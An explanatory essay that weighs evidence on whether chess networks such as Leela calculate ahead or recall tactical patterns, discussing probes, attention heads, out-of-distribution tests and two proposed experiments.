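Parity matters in chess when a player would prefer to pass but has to move. If each side has a few harmless pawn moves left, the player who runs out first has to make a damaging move elsewhere. Zhou and Riis built such a position, equivalent to nim with heaps of three and two counters, in which a player can take only one or two counters at a time. White wins by reducing the heap of three to two and then copying each of Black's moves in the other heap.

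One test used a convolutional Leela network with 30 blocks, an older design than the transformer that Jenner and colleagues studied. Its policy gave the winning pawn move 20.7% and a losing pawn move 50.4%. But its value output gave White a 90.3% chance after the winning move and 18.4% after the losing one, so the search corrected the mistake after examining a few positions.

The policy would have avoided this mistake if it had accounted for the same network's evaluation of the board one move later. This is some evidence against even short look-ahead in that position, but it comes from one artificial example. The value output was correct, so the example does not show that Leela cannot handle parity. Zhou and Riis say Leela's networks generally struggle in such positions, but they do not measure how often.

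The most serious chess error in Zhou and Riis's paper has no clear connection with parity. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, White had a forced mate in five that started with a quiet rook move, and Leela missed it after searching more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis attribute the miss to the policy, which preferred a rook check. But the policy ranked the correct move second, with 16.5%, so the search probably went wrong later in the line. The value output gave White about a 64% chance after either move, far too low for a forced mate. A conventional engine would normally find such a mate almost immediately, because it does not rely on a policy network to choose which replies to examine.

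## Is it search, or recall of tactical patterns?

Leela finds the knight sacrifice on g6, which works only because a rook can mate on h4 two moves later, but it misses other mates of the same length. Both facts are consistent with motif recall, look-ahead along a single line, and internal search. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the position, the line, or the activations.

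| Test | Motif recall | Look-ahead along one line | Internal search | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar positions | The network fails even on short tactics if training contained nothing similar | It still finds short forced lines, as long as the pieces move normally | It also chooses correctly between unfamiliar lines | Partly, and mostly on other chess transformers |
| Longer lines | Accuracy depends on how common the pattern is | Accuracy falls as the line gets longer | Accuracy falls with length, and faster if the opponent has several good replies | Length yes, the other two factors no |
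| Competing lines | Each first move gets a score from its own pattern | If the preferred line fails, the network plays a generally sound move | If the preferred line fails, the network switches to the next-best line | Partly, with results that fit more than one explanation |
| Adding a future move to the activations | No systematic effect | The network prepares for that move | The network prepares for that move only if its line is better than the others | No successful test |

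The table omits the removal of information about a future move because this should harm the network's play under all three explanations, provided that the stored pattern includes the move's target square. Testing longer lines is nearly as uninformative, since long combinations are also rare.

### A pattern that includes its follow-up

A forum user called p.b. gave the most detailed argument for recall in the discussion under the post by Jenner and colleagues. Suppose the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often right when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. The network will sometimes play the move when it doesn't work, and training on those positions adds exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that could block the check from h6, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. With enough exceptions the pattern becomes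 accurate, and it includes h4 because the rook has to land there.

A network like this would produce much the same experimental results as one that looks ahead. Patching h4 would hide whether Black guards the square. Cutting the connection from h4 to g6 would keep that information from affecting the knight move's score. A probe that starts from g6 could find h4, since the pattern links them. As p.b. put it, the network must have this information either way, and the question is how the information got there.

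One feature that Lin and colleagues found in BT4 makes this possibility more plausible. It marks squares where an opposing rook or queen threatens to give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. In the knight puzzle, White's rook can reach h4 in one move and would then face the king on h8 with only the h7 pawn between them. A similar feature for the player's own rook could therefore mark the danger on the h-file even if nothing in the network represented the pawn's capture on g6. About 98% of the squares that the feature marks fit the rule, but it marks only 39.5% of the squares that do. Lin and colleagues suggest that such features cover narrower cases than the rules written to describe them, as one might expect from a large collection of patterns.

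The pattern of squares that L12H12 responds to also fits recall. Cruz treats it as a sign of a general mechanism because it works at several points in a line, but "sacrifice, capture, follow-up" also describes a tactical motif well.

The head's position in the network is further evidence against a step-by-step calculation. It transfers all its information at once, in layer 12, so it cannot carry information from the 5th move's target square to the 3rd's and then pass the result on to the 1st's. In some longer puzzles it connects the 5th move's target square directly to the 1st's. This looks more like collecting information from several relevant squares than working back through a line one move at a time, although earlier layers may already have worked through the line. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

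### Working out what the rook would do

Recall explains why h4 matters, but it explains the results for the piece-movement heads less well. In puzzles with longer lines, blocking the 3rd target square in the heads for the piece that will land there did much more damage than blocking it in the heads for other pieces. If the network had only stored the fact that a certain arrangement wins, there would be little need for it to compute what a rook could attack from a square the rook has not reached.

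In the knight puzzle, the black pawn on h7 blocks the rook's line from h4 to h8 until it captures the knight. A defender of recall can argue that the pattern has to include a check for whether this line is open, but the line is closed in the current position. To link h4 to h8, the network has to allow for the pawn's departure, either by representing the 2nd move or by having learned to ignore this pawn. The published experiments do not show which it does.

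Another argument for computation is that Leela seems to use the same mechanisms for many different tactics. The probe for the 3rd target square uses the same two small matrices for every puzzle. If each motif had its own way of storing its follow-up, such a simple probe would probably not reach 92% accuracy. A single attention head also connects 1st and 3rd moves across a wide variety of positions. In his exchange with p.b., Jenner cited these shared mechanisms as his reason for thinking Leela does something more general than matching individual patterns. He considered the attention head stronger evidence than the probe.

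The shared format might still represent something broader than a future move, such as "a square that matters for the attack". *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It examines pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king to check, in the 270-million-parameter transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. A probe could detect pins, and changing the activations along the pin direction altered the network's predicted win percentage. But an equally strong change along a direction for a broader concept, a king in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, had an even larger effect. The network's recommended move rarely changed.

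Jenner and colleagues measured the effect on the correct move itself, so the last problem applies less to their work, but the first still applies. In the knight puzzle, a good control would be to patch a square that is not part of the winning line but from which a white piece could threaten the king. They did compare against the most influential other square in each puzzle, which covers some such cases but doesn't separate them from the rest.

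There is also direct evidence that Leela's look-ahead, whatever its form, is unreliable as search. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela plays. Leela would have avoided nearly all of these mistakes if, when choosing a move, it had compared the two resulting positions as accurately as its value output does when given them directly.

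### Composed problems

After the discussion with Jenner, p.b. ran an experiment, described in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). If Leela chooses the first move of a mating line because it has worked out the mate, its value output should also predict a win. p.b. tested this on composed chess problems, which tend to have unusual positions and surprising solutions. Out of 193,704 problems from a German collection, 54,424 had ordinary rules and a solution that Stockfish confirmed. Only 1,895 of those had a single winning first move.

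Leela's policy found that move in just over half of the 1,895 problems. Its value output gave an average winning chance of around 40% in the mating problems Leela solved and around 30% in those it failed. The average for solved problems changed little with the length of the mate. When White was far behind in material, the predicted chance of winning fell to almost zero, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

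The low predictions are good evidence that Leela often chooses the first move of a composed problem without having established that the move wins, but weaker evidence about other positions. Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move by luck, because it happens to look natural. The filter used to select his own puzzles makes lucky solutions less likely. p.b. had also considered filtering with a weaker network but thought people would object that the puzzles had been chosen to make transformers look bad.

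Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, which p.b. took as evidence against calculation. This result is hard to interpret because composers write long and short problems differently. p.b. suggested that the first move of a short problem is usually more surprising, since the composer has fewer later moves to make clever. In puzzles from ordinary games, BT4's accuracy falls as the puzzles get longer.

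p.b. and Jenner ended up closer in their views than the post's title suggests. p.b. accepted that the results also fit a mixture of mostly recall and occasional help from look-ahead. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

### Extra queens and shuffled pieces

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, had more control over what their network had seen. They started with positions that Ruoss and colleagues had collected and removed about 2.5 million that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same color. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the remaining positions to predict Stockfish's best move. They then tested it on the kinds of positions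 they had removed and on others even further from normal chess, without restricting it to legal moves.

| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colored bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Test positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
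| Many white knights and rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The puzzle results are the most relevant because puzzles usually have only one good move. The network completely solved 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the difference is a little under two standard errors. A network that relied on memorised whole positions could not have solved the unfamiliar puzzles at nearly the same rate.

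Recall of smaller patterns could still explain the result. If someone added a third white queen in a distant corner of the knight puzzle, the king, pawn, knight and rook would still form the same pattern, and a network could play the sacrifice by recalling it, regardless of the extra queen. Mészáros and colleagues did not separate puzzles in which the extra piece is part of the solution from those in which it plays no part. Only the first kind would test whether the network can find a new solution.

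All four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles were attempts to move a pinned piece. In one, the network chose a queen move to g2 that would apparently give mate, but was illegal because it exposed Black's own king to the white queen on b3. Such mistakes were rare, given that 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece.

On the boards full of knights and rooks, the network played mostly legal moves but no longer played well. Its move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time. By a rough count, White has about 70 legal moves on such a board, so a random move would be in the top ten about as often. These boards probably allow many quick wins, and Stockfish's ranking of equally good moves is partly arbitrary, so the low agreement exaggerates the failure. Still, the result suggests that a network can learn how the pieces move without being able to use that knowledge to find a win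 in a strange position.

The results for Chess960 (Fischer random chess) depended on the opponents. In tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network's relative rating was 88 ± 26 in standard chess and −110 ± 26 in Chess960. Against people and bots on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches equally well in both games, while people, like the network, lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960.

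Lack of opening knowledge cannot fully explain the drop against Stockfish. In the Chess960 tournament, Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, so the network took over only once the opening was largely finished. Either its tactics or its judgment of the resulting positions must have been worse, but full games are not enough to tell which.

The network also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. It finished last but won 76 of its 250 games as Black. Capturing undefended pieces helps in both standard chess and Horde, so the network could have won these games without inferring the new objective.

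These tests used a much weaker network than Leela, and a stronger network might look ahead more. Evidence from language models is even less direct. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that language models play decently in positions similar to those probably in their training data, but that their play is brittle in other positions. Those models did not learn to play from millions of searched positions, so their failures are weak evidence about networks that did.

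### Greater skill and deeper layers

If stronger play comes from following lines further, a network might use more of its layers when it plays better. Litman could test this on a single network, an eight-layer version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters, by raising its rating setting from 700 to 2500.

The average depth of the heads that matter for a move is

D = Σ ℓ · m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ,

where m_ℓ is the total change in the move's score, up or down, from removing the heads in layer ℓ one at a time. If only layers 2 and 6 matter, with totals of 3 and 1, then D = (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If their totals become equal, D rises to 4.

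D rose with rating for every type of move Litman examined, including quiet moves and blunders. For moves that simply lose a piece, it rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though these moves became less probable. Greater depth is therefore not specific to finding good combinations. The deeper heads might be detecting why a blunder is bad, which would involve looking at the opponent's reply, but the measurements cannot show this.

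The comparison between tactics fits look-ahead less well. To isolate what was specific to the solution, Litman subtracted the increase for the best other move in the same position. Mates delivered by a knight to a trapped king had an extra increase of 0.30 layers, and attacks uncovered by moving a piece out of the way had 0.28. Sacrifices had 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. If deeper layers calculated further ahead, sacrifices like the knight move to g6 should need them more than most moves do. Long solutions without a mate did not stand out either, at 0.10.

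The effects of individual heads suggest what the deeper layers contribute. For knight forks of king and queen, one head in layer 2 made a roughly constant contribution at every rating. As the rating rose, two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as important, and at 2500 they accounted for about 30% of the total effect. The head in layer 5 tends to connect a valuable piece with a square from which a knight would attack both it and another piece. This is a reusable calculation about a square the knight has not reached yet, so it resembles what Leela's piece-movement heads may do. But it concerns the move the player is about to make, not a later one.

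Litman compares the result with research showing that human players plan further ahead as they become more expert. The comparison is suggestive, but network layers are not moves on the board. The study mainly shows that greater skill draws on more specialised geometric calculations in later layers. It gives little evidence that those layers follow longer lines of play.

### What fifteen layers allow

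A forward pass in Leela has 15 layers, which limits how many calculations can build on one another. Suppose three layers establish what the pieces attack, two prepare the final scores, and each future move takes two more. That leaves ten layers, enough for five moves. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a signal from the 7th move might be faint. The limit on layers is also why a forward pass cannot reproduce the external search, in which each of hundreds of simulations depends on the results of earlier ones.

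Comparing lines does not have to take many more layers than following one. A network can develop three continuations at the same time because its attention heads and squares work in parallel. A tree with b moves at each turn and a depth of d has b^d end positions. A parallel program needs about d steps to reach them and another d to bring the results back, choosing the best result at the player's turns and the worst at the opponent's. With two moves at each turn and a depth of three, it can compare eight lines in about six steps.

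Space is the harder limit. With 30 moves at each turn, the same tree has 27,000 end positions, while Leela has 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations between layers to represent everything, so it could not store 27,000 complete boards. It might store only a few promising lines and, for each, only what changes. In the knight puzzle, the only essential changes are that the knight and the pawn leave their squares and the rook arrives on h4. Another participant in the discussion under Jenner and colleagues' post suggested something similar, comparing the process to beam search, which keeps a few promising lines at each step.

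The separate pathways that Lin and colleagues found for different moves are consistent with search, but recall of separate patterns would also produce them. The network could also combine the two. If it has learned that a knight on g6 forces the pawn to capture, it can treat the first two moves as a single step and use the remaining layers to examine the rook's attack. Because the network has so few layers, a mixture seems more likely than pure search or pure recall.

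### How general does a pattern have to be?

Jenner doubts that there is a sharp boundary between search and recall. He imagines a table that lists the right move for every position at one extreme, and an exhaustive search with no chess knowledge at the other. He considers Leela far from both and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

His example starts from the knight puzzle. A network might learn that a bishop on h6 blocks a rook's mate from h4, but fail when the rook is on h3. Or its knowledge might extend to every mate along the h-file, to rook mates on any line, or even to a rook that traps a queen. Each extension makes the knowledge useful in more positions, and at some point it starts to look like calculation. p.b. accepts that the boundary may be blurred, but still thinks calculation can be recognised because it works for combinations that were absent from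 training.

Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. As Jenner explained to Filan, it mainly learned to make legal moves, and it represents the board internally although it never receives one as input. Researchers who examined it in 2024 found many separate rules for updating the board, each covering a small part of it, rather than a single procedure. Leela's representation of the rook's move to h4 could likewise be the combined result of many local rules, even though one simple probe can read it.

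Based on informal tests, Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines. He also describes an alternative in which the network examines only one promising line and plays a safe move if that line fails. He thinks Leela is unlikely to contain a general search procedure that one could redirect toward a different goal.

### Two experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test for recall by controlling a network's training data. They would train two copies of a Leela-style network on the same games, but remove from one copy's data every position in which a sacrifice opens a file for a rook but fails because a bishop can block the check. Both datasets would still include sacrifices of this kind that succeed, and ordinary checks that a bishop blocks.

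The test would use several hundred pairs of positions like the knight puzzle. In one position of each pair, a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 when the rook reaches h4, and Stockfish confirms that the sacrifice fails. In the other, the bishop cannot interfere. If the networks rely on recall, the copy with the gap in its training should play the sacrifice in both positions, while the other copy should reject it when the bishop can block. If they look ahead, both copies should reject it when the bishop can block. The researchers could then add 10, 100 or 1,000 of the missing positions to the first copy's training data to see how many examples it needs. They should also repeat the experiment with training data that also omits blocks by queens and knights, because a network that recalls a fairly general pattern might still recognize the bishop's block if only bishop blocks were missing.

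p.b. proposed a related test, which removes a motif only from the data that train the network to predict mate and leaves it in the data for choosing moves. Jenner expected a narrow motif to generalise anyway, because the two outputs share most of the network. Removing the positions from both kinds of training avoids that problem.

A second experiment would test whether the network compares lines. It needs positions with two good continuations, A and B, whose 3rd moves land on different squares. Mates are unsuitable because the value output is already close to its maximum. In a suitable position, A might win more material than B, with log odds of winning of 2 if only A works, 1 if only B works and 0 if neither does. The researchers would patch the target square of each line's 3rd move with activations from a position where that line fails, then record the value output.

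| How the network judges the position | Neither line disrupted | B disrupted | A disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the patterns it recognises | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Follows only its preferred line, A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compares the lines and takes the better one | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Log odds of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are winning chances of about 95%, 88%, 73% and 50%, so the differences should be easy to measure over a few hundred positions. The researchers should also record the scores of the two first moves before the softmax. If the network compares lines, disrupting A should lower the score of A's first move and make the network prefer B's first move. If it follows only A, it should choose a generally safe move, even though B still wins material.
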